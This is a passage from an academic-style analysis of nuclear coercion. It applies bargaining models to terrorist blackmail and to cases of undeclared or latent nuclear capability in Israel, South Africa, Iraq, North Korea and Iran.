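In each equilibrium the group knows how the government will answer. A real group would have to guess, so the dispute between Pape and Abrahms matters. Suppose a group values an explosion at 10 and a concession at 20, and loses nothing by failing. An attack would succeed 80 percent of the time without warning and 50 percent of the time after a refused threat. Attacking without warning is then worth 8 to the group, and sending a threat is worth more only if the group thinks the government is more than 20 percent likely to concede. Pape's rate of six in eleven is well above that and Abrahms's 7 percent is well below it, so the group's choice could depend on which of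 them it believed.

The game also ends with the explosion, so it leaves out a group that attacks first and bargains afterwards. According to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, after a nuclear attack the attackers or other terrorists would claim to have more bombs hidden in other cities, whether they did or not. Such claims would cause great fear, but a government that heard them from several groups at once would not know whose demands to meet.

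### Secret threats and demands meant for refusal

Ellingsen argues that a group that really wants a concession would make its threat in secret. It has to convince the government that it would kill perhaps a hundred thousand people if refused but would keep its word if the government gave in, and causing public panic would not make that promise more believable. Publicity also makes conceding more embarrassing and gives people warning to leave the likely targets. He concludes that a public nuclear threat is probably either a hoax or a pretence of bargaining by a group that intends to attack anyway.

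He calls this pretence "fake blackmail" and says he has not found it elsewhere in the literature on nuclear terrorism. Unlike a hoaxer, who has no weapon but wants the demand met, a fake blackmailer has a weapon and makes a demand only for show. The fake blackmailer asks for something the government cannot grant, or lets the threat look like a hoax. When the attack comes, some people blame the government for refusing, and the group may win some sympathy for seeming to offer a way out.

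The warning would also give the defenders time, so Ellingsen thinks that terrorists, who tend to avoid operational risks, would seldom try it. In the last example, a warning cuts the chance of a successful attack from 80 to 50 percent. For the warning to be worthwhile, shifting the blame would have to make a successful attack more than 60 percent more valuable to the group.

Because he thinks that conceding to a public threat would be pointless, Ellingsen compares only force and dismissal. Force is at least as good when

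e ≥ F ÷ B

Here F is the downside of using force and B is the extra political damage to a government that dismissed a real threat. If F is 10 and B is 200, the government should act when it thinks the weapon is at least 5 percent likely to be real.

This rule rests on Ellingsen's strange simplifying assumption that a group with a weapon always succeeds, so force saves nobody and only protects the government from blame. If force can stop the attack, as it can in his later game, the threshold falls to F ÷ (B + s × H). With a harm of 1,000 and a 50 percent chance of stopping the attack, it is about 1.4 percent. An anonymous letter with a 1 in 350 chance of being real would still fall below it. If the harm were 1,000,000, the threshold would be about 1 in 50,000, and a government would have to act on nearly every letter. In practice, it would investigate each letter before using force, but the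 game does not include investigation as a separate choice.

The claim that sincere bargainers keep their threats secret is also doubtful. Nobody doubted that Basayev held hostages at Budyonnovsk, and he made his demands publicly. The Russian government still negotiated, and he kept his side of the bargain. The would-be states that Ackerman thinks most likely to bargain might want publicity, because being treated as a power is one of their aims. A government that took every public threat as proof of bad faith would be most likely to misjudge these groups.

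### Whether the group gains from the explosion

Ellingsen assumes in all his games that a group with a weapon would rather set it off than do nothing, and he gives two reasons. A group that would be worse off after an explosion would need the option of leaving its weapon unused, which his game does not include. Such a group would also probably never have gone to the trouble of getting a weapon.

The second reason is plausible for a group that spent years on a nuclear project, but a group could get a weapon in other ways. A faction might seize one when a state collapses, or seek one for prestige and discover that using it would destroy its cause. A group's leaders may also disagree, or change their minds once they have something to lose. These are the groups that McIntosh and Storey have in mind, and the assumption excludes them from the game.

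Blackmail would not necessarily work for a group that would lose by an explosion, since a government that knew this could safely refuse its demands. Ellingsen leaves open how far any government would dare to rely on a terrorist group's calculation of its own interests.

A group that would gain from an explosion has a different problem, because the government may expect it to take a concession and attack anyway. Ellingsen's game partly hides this problem by assuming that such a betrayal would leave the group no better off than simply attacking, since lost support would cancel out the benefit of the concession. If the group could keep that benefit, and valued the explosion at 10 and the concession at 20, it would rather have both. The government would then have no reason to concede unless it got the weapon at the same time.

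A vengeful group that wanted to strike only after a refusal would avoid this problem, but Ellingsen's game cannot represent such a group. In his later versions, the group gets a bonus when the government dismisses a real threat, but it still gains from an explosion after a concession.

A government that could not tell these groups apart would have to guess how common each kind is. In the running example, conceding is worth 250 against a group that is certain to strike if refused and would not strike otherwise. It is worth nothing against a group that would strike either way or not at all. Since conceding gives up 50, the government should do it only if it thinks at least one group in five is of the first kind.

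The government's known policy also affects which groups threaten it before attacking. If a group wants a concession but expects force, it may attack without warning, which in the example raises the expected harm from 500 to 800. Ellingsen accepts that a threat would give the defenders useful time, but still favours a firm policy of force, partly because strong defences may discourage groups from seeking a weapon. Another model in his thesis supports this view because lowering a group's expected chance of success is the most effective way to steer it towards conventional attacks. But if a group already has a weapon and would rather bargain, the policy removes its main reason to send a threat.

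## Undeclared weapons and deliberate ambiguity: Israel, South Africa and Iraq

A few governments, but so far no terrorist group, have had to decide what to do with mass-casualty weapons that they did not admit to having. Israel has kept an undeclared arsenal for more than half a century, and South Africa kept one for about a decade. After 1991, Iraq no longer had its chemical and biological weapons, but its ruler let others go on suspecting that it did.

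### Israel's policy of opacity

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, a policy known as opacity. Since the 1960s its governments have promised not to be the first to introduce such weapons to the Middle East. In September 1969 Prime Minister Golda Meir and President Nixon reached an unwritten agreement on that basis, and the United States stopped its visits to Israel's reactor at Dimona. *The Israeli "Nuclear Alert" of 1973* (Colby, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) describes Israel's restraint as the reason the United States tolerated the programme. The policy has lasted, and Modern Diplomacy's *Israeli Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) still calls the weapons "presumptive".

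Opacity does not create much uncertainty among rivals. Egyptian presidents Nasser and Sadat both said publicly before the 1973 war that Israel had nuclear weapons, so e, the belief that the weapons exist, was already high. This policy lets Israel avoid the reaction to an open admission. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, cite the view that opacity gives Israel a deterrent without inviting sanctions or an arms race.

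Israel's undeclared nuclear arsenal did not prevent the 1973 war but may have limited it. Sadat reportedly told an Israeli minister in 1977 that he had never intended to go deeper into the Sinai because "he knew what Israel had". Colby and colleagues think it reasonable to infer that the arsenal restrained his aims, but think he worried more about Israel's conventional forces and American intervention. Yair Evron, whom they cite, argues that the arsenal played no part, because Sadat never expected to take more than a strip 30 to 40 kilometres wide.

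### Did a nuclear alert bring American arms?

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in the Sinai and on the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in 1967. By midday on 7 October Syrian troops held more than half of the Golan, and Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, feared that Israel would lose. That afternoon he asked Prime Minister Golda Meir to let the head of the atomic energy commission prepare a demonstration of Israel's nuclear capability. Two other ministers objected and Meir refused. Much of this account comes from the Wilson Center's *Interview with Arnan "Sini" Azaryahu*, an aide who was not in the room and heard the story from one of the two ministers who objected.

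Ynetnews' *'If that doesn't help, resort to extreme measures'*, which draws on newly declassified papers, adds that Dayan had already ordered preparations. On the morning of 9 October, ministers learned that he had put a state of emergency into force, and Meir's office told the commission's head to forget about it.

Scholars and journalists disagree about whether Israel used any of this to get weapons from the United States. The journalist Seymour Hersh claimed in his 1991 book *The Samson Option* that the Israeli cabinet decided to arm its nuclear weapons, inform Washington and demand an emergency airlift, which he called nuclear blackmail. Ynetnews also writes that the nuclear issue became a way to pressure the Americans. Asharq Al-Awsat's *October War* quotes a document saying that Simcha Dinitz, Israel's ambassador, "may have introduced an element of nuclear blackmail" into a private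 talk with Henry Kissinger on 9 October, at which nobody took notes. That sentence looks like a later editor's guess, since the same document says Kissinger has never gone on record about it.

Colby and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after searching American archives and interviewing officials. They think that Israel probably did ready its Jericho missiles, that American intelligence probably noticed, and that the Israelis did it as a precaution. Only one official, William Quandt, who handled the Middle East on the National Security Council staff, recalled seeing the intelligence report, and he said it had no visible effect on policy. The minutes of the committee that managed the crisis do not mention Israeli nuclear activity, although the committee discussed Soviet threats at length later that month. Kissinger and Dinitz both denied there had been a threat.

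Raz (2014), in *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair*, doubts there was an early alert. He suggests that Quandt was remembering 17 October, when Israel left a Jericho battery uncamouflaged after an American satellite spotted Soviet Scud missiles in Egypt. The Israeli chief of staff expected Soviet satellites to see the battery and Moscow to tell Egypt, which would have to guess what warheads the missiles carried. Ynetnews's later account of the emergency declared on Dayan's instructions makes it harder to believe that nothing happened before 17 October.

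Colby and colleagues also argue that the timing counts against Israeli pressure. They date the American decision to resupply Israel to 11 October and the start of the main airlift to the 13th, several days after the report that Quandt remembered. But Kissinger told Dinitz on the evening of the 9th, the day of their private talk, that Nixon had approved most of Israel's list and would replace lost aircraft and tanks. The timing therefore does not rule out pressure. It does not prove it either, because Dinitz had also told Kissinger that morning that Israel had lost more than 400 tanks to the Egyptians, and Kissinger had assumed until then that Israel could win without much help. Colby and colleagues attribute the airlift itself to Sadat's rejection of a ceasefire, Soviet deliveries to the Arab states, and political pressure at home.

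A formal ultimatum is unlikely, since the minutes contain no trace of one. A quiet hint is harder to rule out, and the Americans may not have needed one. Quandt wrote that officials knew a desperate Israel might turn to its nuclear weapons, which "created a kind of blackmail potential" even if nobody mentioned it. The CIA director at the time said the weapons were in the back of officials' minds but did not influence their judgement.

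The compliance condition shows why such an unspoken threat might work on a friend. Suppose Washington thought that Israel was 1 percent likely to use a nuclear weapon if it ran short of arms and 0.1 percent likely if it did not. With a harm of 10,000, sending arms would reduce the expected harm by 90, which Washington would weigh against the anger of Arab oil producers. Israel would not have to promise anything in return, because it had a reason to use the weapon only if it faced defeat, and more tanks and aircraft made defeat less likely. By contrast, meeting a hidden group's demand for a prisoner's release would not automatically make an attack less likely.

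### South Africa's plan to reveal its bombs

South African leaders planned to do deliberately what Israel may have done unintentionally. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reports that the defence minister, P. W. Botha, approved a three-phase strategy in 1978. In the first phase, the government would neither acknowledge nor deny its nuclear capability. In the second, if an enemy threatened South African territory, it would consider telling the United States or other powers privately, so that they would intervene. In the third, if they did not intervene, it would consider a public demonstration, such as an underground test.

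The American political scientist Vipin Narang calls this a catalytic strategy because the weapon is meant to make someone else react. The Arms Control Association's review of his book on regional nuclear powers lists two alternatives. Under assured retaliation, a state threatens that a nuclear attack will certainly bring nuclear retaliation. Under asymmetric escalation, it threatens to use nuclear weapons first in response to a conventional attack.

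South Africa's enemy was a Soviet-backed force, such as the Cuban troops then in Angola. Telling a friendly power about the weapons raised e where the government wanted it raised, with less risk that someone would destroy the weapons than if it had told the enemy. This partly avoided the disclosure problem, but it still carried risk. When the Soviet Union discovered preparations for a South African nuclear test in the Kalahari desert in 1977, Western governments pressed South Africa to cancel it.

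South Africa never went beyond phase one, because the attack it feared never came. It had built six bombs and started a seventh when it ended the programme and dismantled them, according to NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview*. President F. W. de Klerk first told the public about the bombs in 1993.

Nobody can therefore say whether the plan would have worked, but there are reasons for doubt. South African officials told the Institute for Science and International Security that using the bombs would have been akin to suicide. The FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* says that the government never intended to use them. If Western officials had believed this, they would have had little reason to fear a nuclear strike. They might still have wanted to prevent a public test, which would have damaged efforts to stop the spread of nuclear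 weapons and had much milder consequences for South Africa than a strike. The threat in phase two was therefore fairly believable but fairly small, and Western leaders would have had to weigh it against the political damage of sending forces to defend the apartheid government.

Narang's comparison of nuclear strategies also counts against it. An H-Diplo/ISSF discussion of his book reports his finding that asymmetric escalation seems to deter conventional attacks, and he told MIT News that possessing nuclear weapons does not always deter them. An attacker facing a catalytic strategy has to fear only that a third country, the defender's patron, will get involved. It may doubt that the patron will come, or expect to win before the patron arrives, and in phase one it may not know that the defender has a weapon to reveal.

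### Iraq's missing weapons

Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the war of 1980 to 1988. According to the Arms Control Association, Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for Iraqi weapons after the 2003 invasion, testified that Saddam Hussein believed these weapons had saved Iraq from defeat. Duelfer also testified that Saddam believed his chemical and biological weapons had deterred the United States from overthrowing him after the Gulf War of 1991. Duelfer's team found that Saddam credited the weapons with helping to crush a Shia revolt in southern Iraq that year.

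By the late 1990s Iraq no longer had mass-casualty weapons. When Saddam told his inner circle this, someone suggested removing all doubt, but he refused because he thought it would encourage his enemies to attack. Baliga and Sjöström use this as an example of "deterrence by doubt". According to RFE/RL, Duelfer's inspectors concluded that the ambiguity was aimed mainly at Iran and that many senior Iraqi officers were themselves unsure until late 2002 whether the weapons existed. That uncertainty could also help keep domestic enemies afraid, and it meant that Iraqi officers could not convincingly tell foreigners the weapons were gone.

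Duelfer's report, as quoted by Britain's Iraq Inquiry, says Saddam also wanted the UN to lift its economic sanctions while he kept the ability to rebuild his weapons later. He therefore had to persuade the West that he had disarmed while Iran went on believing he was armed. Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD* says he eventually realised he needed to convince Western governments that the weapons were gone. He let UN inspectors return in November 2002, and the United States and its allies invaded four months later.

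It is impossible to say whether doubt about Iraq's weapons deterred Iran. Iran did not invade, but it was still recovering from eight years of war. The doubt did help Saddam Hussein's opponents in Washington argue for the invasion that removed him.

### When doubt protects and when it invites attack

Baliga and Sjöström's model explains how the same doubt can have both effects. A small state may secretly try to build advanced weapons, and a big one then decides whether to attack without knowing whether it succeeded. The payoffs they assume lead to a simple rule. Attacking pays when

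G > e × (W − D)

G is what the attacker would gain by attacking an unarmed state, and it can be negative. W is the extra harm the attacker would suffer if the other state used its weapons in self-defence. D is the harm the attacker expects if it leaves the weapons in place, including the chance that a reckless government will give them to terrorists. Attacking yields G − e × W on average, and holding back yields −e × D.

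If W is larger than D, suspicion protects the small state, because a higher e means the attacker must stand to gain more for an attack to be worthwhile. If D is larger than W, suspicion makes an attack more attractive. The table applies this rule to Iraq with invented numbers.

| Possible attacker | W | D | Attacks if e = 50% and G is above | Attacks if e = 5% and G is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
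| Iran | 100 | 20 | 40 | 4 |
| United States | 30 | 200 | −85 | −8.5 |

Suppose Iran would gain 20 by attacking an unarmed Iraq, while the United States would lose 30 by invading one. Iran holds back only if it thinks the weapons are more than 25 percent likely to exist, and the United States only if it thinks they are less than about 18 percent likely. If both see the same evidence and reach the same estimate, Saddam cannot keep both away. If the Americans expected to lose 60 by invading an unarmed Iraq, any shared estimate between 25 and 35 percent would keep both away. Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, models a similar dilemma and finds that ambiguity can be a stable choice, depending on how hawkish the two adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

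D also depends on what the big state thinks of the small state's rulers. After the September 2001 attacks, American leaders worried much more about a hostile government arming terrorists, so a level of suspicion they had previously tolerated became a reason for war. D would probably be larger still for a hidden group that threatens mass murder, so a more believable weapon would strengthen the case for attacking the group.

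Baliga and Sjöström mainly studied whether ambiguity spreads weapons, and found that it can reduce their spread. If inspectors always reveal the truth, a state found to be unarmed may be attacked, so it has a strong reason to arm. If nobody can tell, an unarmed state already has some protection and may not bother to build weapons. Both countries can be better off. The drawback is an occasional mistake, such as the big state attacking an armed state that it guessed was unarmed.

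Armed states may also prefer silence, because revealing the weapons could convince the big state that it is dealing with a reckless government. A North Korean vice minister once told visiting American scientists that Washington might act against his country if they reported that it had nuclear weapons. The model assumes that inspectors are perfectly reliable and that attacks always remove the danger, and neither is true in practice.

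### Going to war over a suspicion

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, examine when a government will attack a rival that might be building a weapon it fears. If the government can see everything the rival does, there is no war, because the rival knows that building the weapon would bring an attack and so does not build it. If the programme might escape notice, the rival is tempted to finish the weapon before the government can react. Knowing this, the government may attack without conclusive evidence that the rival is building one.

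A simple version of this guessing game shows how often it could go wrong. Suppose the rival would gain 100 from having a bomb and lose 40 by building it. The government would lose 50 by fighting a war that stopped any programme, and 400 if the rival got the bomb. The government has no intelligence on whether the rival is building a bomb, and a war would hurt the rival equally either way.

If the government never attacked, the rival would always build. If it always attacked, the rival would have no reason to build, and then the government would have no reason to attack. The only stable outcome is for the rival to build one time in eight and the government to attack six times in ten, because neither can then do better by changing its behaviour. Seven attacks in eight would then hit a state that was not building. Game Theory 101's *Why did the Iraq War happen?* calls this outcome accidental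 preventive war, which looks foolish afterwards but was reasonable given what the attacker knew.

On Duck of Minerva, Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to Iraq and reject the common view that misperception and irrationality caused the war. The limits of American intelligence support them to some extent. Duelfer said that the analysts had few sources inside Iraq and too little "ground truth", according to PBS (2004). President Bush also defended the invasion after Duelfer had reported, saying that Saddam had kept the knowledge, materials, means and intent to produce weapons of mass destruction. This argument concerns future weapons, as the theory would predict.

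But the United States knew more than the government in the guessing game. United Nations inspectors had been working in Iraq for months, and in early March 2003 they reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. More inspections would have cost much less than an invasion and might have reduced e further. Uncertainty therefore explains why an invasion could seem reasonable, but it does not explain well why the United States would not wait. Saddam expected the Americans to act against him whatever he did, which gave him less reason to dispel the doubt that he thought protected him from Iran.

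### Deterring enemies and drawing in friends

Hidden arsenals, real or imagined, served these three governments as a deterrent. Israel may also have used its arsenal to get help from a patron without mentioning the weapons, and South Africa planned to use its own to get such help but never did. An undeclared weapon suits both purposes because an enemy that fears it can stay away, and a patron can send arms, without either side mentioning the reason.

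To compel an enemy, the owner has to say what it wants and what will happen otherwise, which is hard to do while denying that the weapon exists. An open threat would also lose the benefits of secrecy. Dayan's proposal for a demonstration would have broken the promise on which American tolerance rested, and Colby and colleagues expect that it would have brought international condemnation and demands that Israel disarm. Israel's ministers rejected the proposal even though the country was losing ground on two fronts. All the compellent threats by Israel and South Africa in Sechser's dataset failed, but none of them is known to have been nuclear.

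The nearest thing to a success is a speculative claim about the Golan Heights. On 7 October 1973, Syrian troops stopped advancing although the way ahead seemed open and daylight remained. The Israeli military historian Martin van Creveld speculated that Israel might have dropped a veiled nuclear hint to Damascus. If a hint did halt the advance, it would count as compellence, because Syria stopped something it had already begun. Colby and colleagues list ordinary explanations, including heavy casualties, fuel shortages and orders to wait for the next wave of troops. Syria had also planned to go no further than the Jordan River without new orders. Syria probably could not have detected a change in Israel's missiles itself, so Israel would have had to send a more obvious message. Colby and colleagues found no sign of such a message, though they had little access to Arab sources.

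## Bargaining with the ability to build a bomb

In March 1977 Ivan Kukoč, a Yugoslav general, warned other governments that his country would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. He said that whether it built them depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". The country had reactors and a small plant for separating plutonium, but no bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann's *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) begins with this episode. Kukoč could make the threat openly because Yugoslavia had no nuclear weapons to hide, whereas a government with an undeclared arsenal would have to admit to its weapons.

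Nuclear latency is the ability to build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly without having built one. In *Influence Without Arms*, a talk on his book of the same name, Fuhrmann (2024) counts 33 countries since the 1940s that have been able to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the hardest step towards a bomb. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

A latent state usually threatens to build a weapon, not to use one. This makes H smaller in the compliance condition, because a rival's bomb is less terrible than the loss of a city. But it makes the coercer's resolve, r, more credible. Although building the bomb may bring sanctions and a large bill, it also gives the state an arsenal it may well want. For the same reason, the target may suspect that the state will build the bomb whatever it is offered.

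### Too little capability and too much

Volpe (2023), in *Leveraging Latency*, asks why some states have won concessions from superpowers by threatening to acquire nuclear weapons while many others have failed. He finds that a state needs enough capability to make the threat serious, but not so much that nobody believes its promise to stop. The publisher's summary places this middle range around the point where a state can first produce the material for a bomb.

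The table below illustrates the argument with invented numbers. The target would lose 200 if the state got a bomb and 50 by conceding.

| What the state can do | Chance of a bomb after a refusal (p) | Chance of a bomb after a concession (q) | Value of conceding | Does conceding pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a research reactor | 10% | 5% | 10 | No |
| Has just learned to make bomb material | 60% | 15% | 90 | Yes |
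| Has material for several bombs | 90% | 75% | 30 | No |

The state in the last row is the most likely to build a bomb if refused, but it has a third of the leverage of the state in the middle row. This is a version of the assurance dilemma, in which strengthening a threat weakens the promise not to carry it out if the other side complies.

In a 2017 article quoted in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Volpe argued that states struggle to gain leverage once they "can produce and weaponize fissile material", because others then expect them to build a bomb anyway. Fuhrmann disagrees. He argues that these states can still show restraint, for example by keeping to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and by not working on explosives. Japan's case supports his view. American intelligence estimated in 1999 that Japan could build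 a crude bomb within a year, but few people expect it to do so.

Volpe's four cases are Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran. The main things they wanted and got were these:

| State | What it wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1960s | A firm American promise of defence, and the return of Okinawa without American nuclear weapons | Both; Okinawa returned to Japan in 1972 |
| West Germany, 1960s | A share in NATO's nuclear forces, and NPT terms that spared its civil nuclear industry | A seat on NATO's Nuclear Planning Group and a large role for European inspectors, but no share in the weapons |
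| North Korea, 1994 | Energy, and better relations with the United States | Fuel oil, and a promise of two reactors that nobody finished |
| Iran, 2015 | Relief from sanctions, and acceptance of its enrichment | Both, until the United States left the agreement in 2018 |

It is hard to say how much latency contributed to the first two results. The United States wanted to keep its bases in Japan, protests against American rule in Okinawa were growing, and either government could end the security treaty from 1970. Japan and West Germany also depended on American protection, which they might have lost by building a bomb. This risk made their promises of restraint easier to believe, but also gave Washington reason to doubt that they would carry out the threat.

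A protector can also use that dependence against the state making the threat. In the 1970s South Korea tried to buy a plutonium plant from France. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, wrote that Washington should make it "indelibly clear that far more than our nuclear support is at stake", including American help with South Korea's security. South Korea gave up the plant in 1976.

### North Korea's freeze

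In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1994 it unloaded reactor fuel at Yongbyon that contained enough plutonium for several bombs. The Clinton administration considered bombing the site. After former President Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and two reactors of a type less suited to producing bomb material.

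Each side could check that the other was keeping the bargain. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon during the eight-year freeze and could see that the reactor was off, and North Korea could see whether the oil arrived. Paying in instalments also limits the loss if the bargain fails. If a target pays 5 a year instead of 50 at once and the freeze fails after three years, it has lost 15.

However, the inspectors could verify only what they could see. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium. The United States stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the NPT in January 2003.

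A year later North Korea invited a group of Americans to Yongbyon, including Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Fuhrmann recounts that the hosts handed Hecker a glass jar of plutonium metal and told the visitors that they had now seen North Korea's deterrent, though they had not been shown a weapon. North Korea could show this much partly because it did not rely on secrecy alone. Its large army and its artillery within range of Seoul made an attack on Yongbyon dangerous even if everyone knew where the plutonium was.

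In 2005 North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear programmes, but in October 2006 it tested a bomb. Four months after the test it agreed to shut down the Yongbyon reactor again in return for up to a million tons of fuel oil or equivalent aid, and in 2008 the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The talks broke down that winter over how to verify what North Korea had declared, and the country tested a second bomb in May 2009.

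The second bargain was worth less to North Korea than the two promised reactors, as one would expect from Volpe's argument, since North Korea had gone past the middle range. But the experience of 2002 also gave the United States reason to be cautious. North Korea still got something for a promise that few people can have trusted, because shutting down the reactor limited how much more plutonium it could make.

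### Latency as a deterrent

Fuhrmann is mainly interested in deterrence, which does not require a state to extract anything. He describes three ways a latent state can discourage an attack. It can threaten to build a bomb if attacked, which he calls deterrence by proliferation. It can threaten to build one and then use it, which he calls delayed attack. Or it can let others suspect that it already has one, as Saddam Hussein tried to do, which is deterrence by doubt.

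After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam also began a crash programme to build a first bomb by April 1991. The American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, feared that Iraq might already have a bomb to use on his troops. The ground war began anyway on 24 February 1991 and ended within days.

This illustrates one of the three problems Fuhrmann identifies. First, the punishment comes late, so an attacker may win before it arrives or care less about a harm that a later government will face. Second, building or using a bomb also hurts the state that does it, which makes the threat less believable. Third, a programme that frightens a rival may provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Fuhrmann and a colleague counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear plants.

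He argues that latency helps when a state can already make bomb material, the stakes are high enough for it to want a bomb, and others believe it will not build one unless provoked. The last condition is essential for deterrence by proliferation. It matters less for deterrence by delayed attack, and it undermines deterrence by doubt, because a state that convinces everyone of its restraint also convinces them it has no bomb.

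Fuhrmann and his collaborators identified about 250 enrichment and plutonium plants around the world. He then took pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010 and compared how similarly they voted at the United Nations before and after one of them became able to make bomb material. Their votes became 8 to 12 percent more similar over at least the next six years if that state showed restraint, and 10 to 32 percent less similar if it was racing for a bomb.

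Fuhrmann (2024) also found that restrained latent states had fewer international crises, that their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons, and that those allied with the United States eventually hosted more American troops. States racing for a bomb faced a significant risk of preventive attack. *Reaping Rewards* used methods designed to separate causation from coincidence, but a state may find it easier to show restraint when relations with its rival are already improving. United Nations votes are also very different from concessions made under threat.

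Other scholars have found much less benefit in latency. Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark, whom Fuhrmann quotes, concluded in 2017 that "latency by itself provides few security benefits". The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz thought that only finished weapons deter and that the ability to build them invites instability. Fuhrmann's position is closer to theirs than it first appears, since he expects the benefits to be small and unreliable even when his conditions hold. He and Volpe also disagree less than they seem to. Fuhrmann expects a state to have more influence the closer it is to the bomb, but much of that influence comes from the fear of an eventual nuclear attack, and that fear does not require anyone to believe a promise not to build.

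### Iran's missing uranium

Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former Iranian president, once said that mastering the production of nuclear fuel would show Iran's neighbours that attacking it was "foolhardy". Iran did master it. The 2015 agreement limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67 percent, but after the United States withdrew, Iran enriched it to as much as 60 percent, not far below the 90 percent a bomb would normally need. CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran* reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, in theory enough for about ten bombs. The IAEA had no sign of a systematic weapons programme.

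Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in before the twelve-day war ended. Both countries attacked again on 28 February 2026. Fuhrmann's conditions offer one explanation, because Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent, which made its restraint hard to believe and gave its enemies a motive to attack. Iran had also stopped short of a bomb, so they could attack without fearing immediate nuclear retaliation.

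Inspectors have not been able to verify Iran's stock of enriched uranium since June 2025. Nobody doubts that the stock existed, whereas the usual uncertainty about a hidden weapon is whether there is one. Other governments know roughly what Iran had but not where it is, what condition it is in, or whether Iran has taken steps to turn it into a weapon. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the stock had not moved from Isfahan. An attacker would have to destroy more than nine-tenths of it, because the remaining tenth would in theory be enough for one bomb.

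Iran has tried to get concessions in return for giving inspectors access to its nuclear sites. In September 2025 it agreed in Cairo to let them back into undamaged sites. European governments then restored United Nations sanctions, partly because Iran had not clarified the status of its enriched uranium, and Iran halted the agreement, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. That November Iran told the IAEA that any cooperation would depend on a decision by its security council. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that a year later Iran was refusing to discuss new inspections while the American president threatened further attacks. Iran's security chief has also ruled out sending the uranium abroad under any deal (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium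 Won't Leave Country*).

Iran may be hiding the uranium to protect it, not to bargain with it. It still denies wanting a bomb, and its ambassador to the IAEA called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible" during a war. Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* cites the foreign minister's complaint that the attacks of June 2025 began less than a day after the IAEA's board passed a resolution against Iran. This is the disclosure problem again, since telling inspectors where the uranium is could help an attacker target it. Iran could have both motives, because uranium that survives also gives it more leverage in negotiations.

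So far the doubt has brought Iran more trouble than concessions. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the UN Security Council. New sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China have vetoes, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear 'non-compliance'*. The United States has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. In late November President Trump said that he would certainly hit a site called Pickaxe Mountain if he attacked again, but that the United States had seen no real activity there (Sky News Arabia's *عراقجي*).

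Iran backs its most explicit demands in 2026 with a visible harm, its obstruction of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil. According to the Indian news site ETV Bharat (2026), Iran offers to restore security there within 48 hours if the United States meets its terms, which include lifting a naval blockade, easing sanctions, releasing frozen funds and formally ending the war. Schelling advised compellers to start a harm that they themselves can bear and can stop, and a blocked strait fits that advice far better than missing uranium does. Even so, the United States had not accepted the terms by early December.

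The IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that its inspectors could not verify the location or state of the 440.9 kilograms, or find 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). The agency could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use. A day earlier, Trump had suggested he did not need a deal. Iran's foreign ministry then said it had held no recent nuclear talks and did not plan to reduce enrichment, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026).

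Reports differ about the main obstacle in the US-Iran talks. Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) points to the uranium, and The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) to the strait. The uranium still matters to Washington. Vice President JD Vance wrote to Iran's security chief in late October that talks to avert American attacks would have to cover the nuclear question, and on 3 December he met officials from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates to coordinate channels to Tehran (Heute's *USA suchen Ausweg aus Iran-Konflikt*).

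### What a group without a country could copy

A group that had some of what it needed for a mass-casualty weapon could also threaten to finish building it. Like a latent state, it might want to do this anyway, so the threat would be fairly easy to believe. Volpe's trade-off would apply too, so more progress would not necessarily bring more leverage.

But a group would find it much harder to stay in the middle range. Japan can run enrichment plants because the NPT allows civil nuclear work and the plants have a peaceful use. A private group has no such explanation for holding bomb material, which is a crime almost everywhere. The target would therefore expect the group to go on to build a weapon whether or not anyone paid it to stop, so p and q would be nearly equal.

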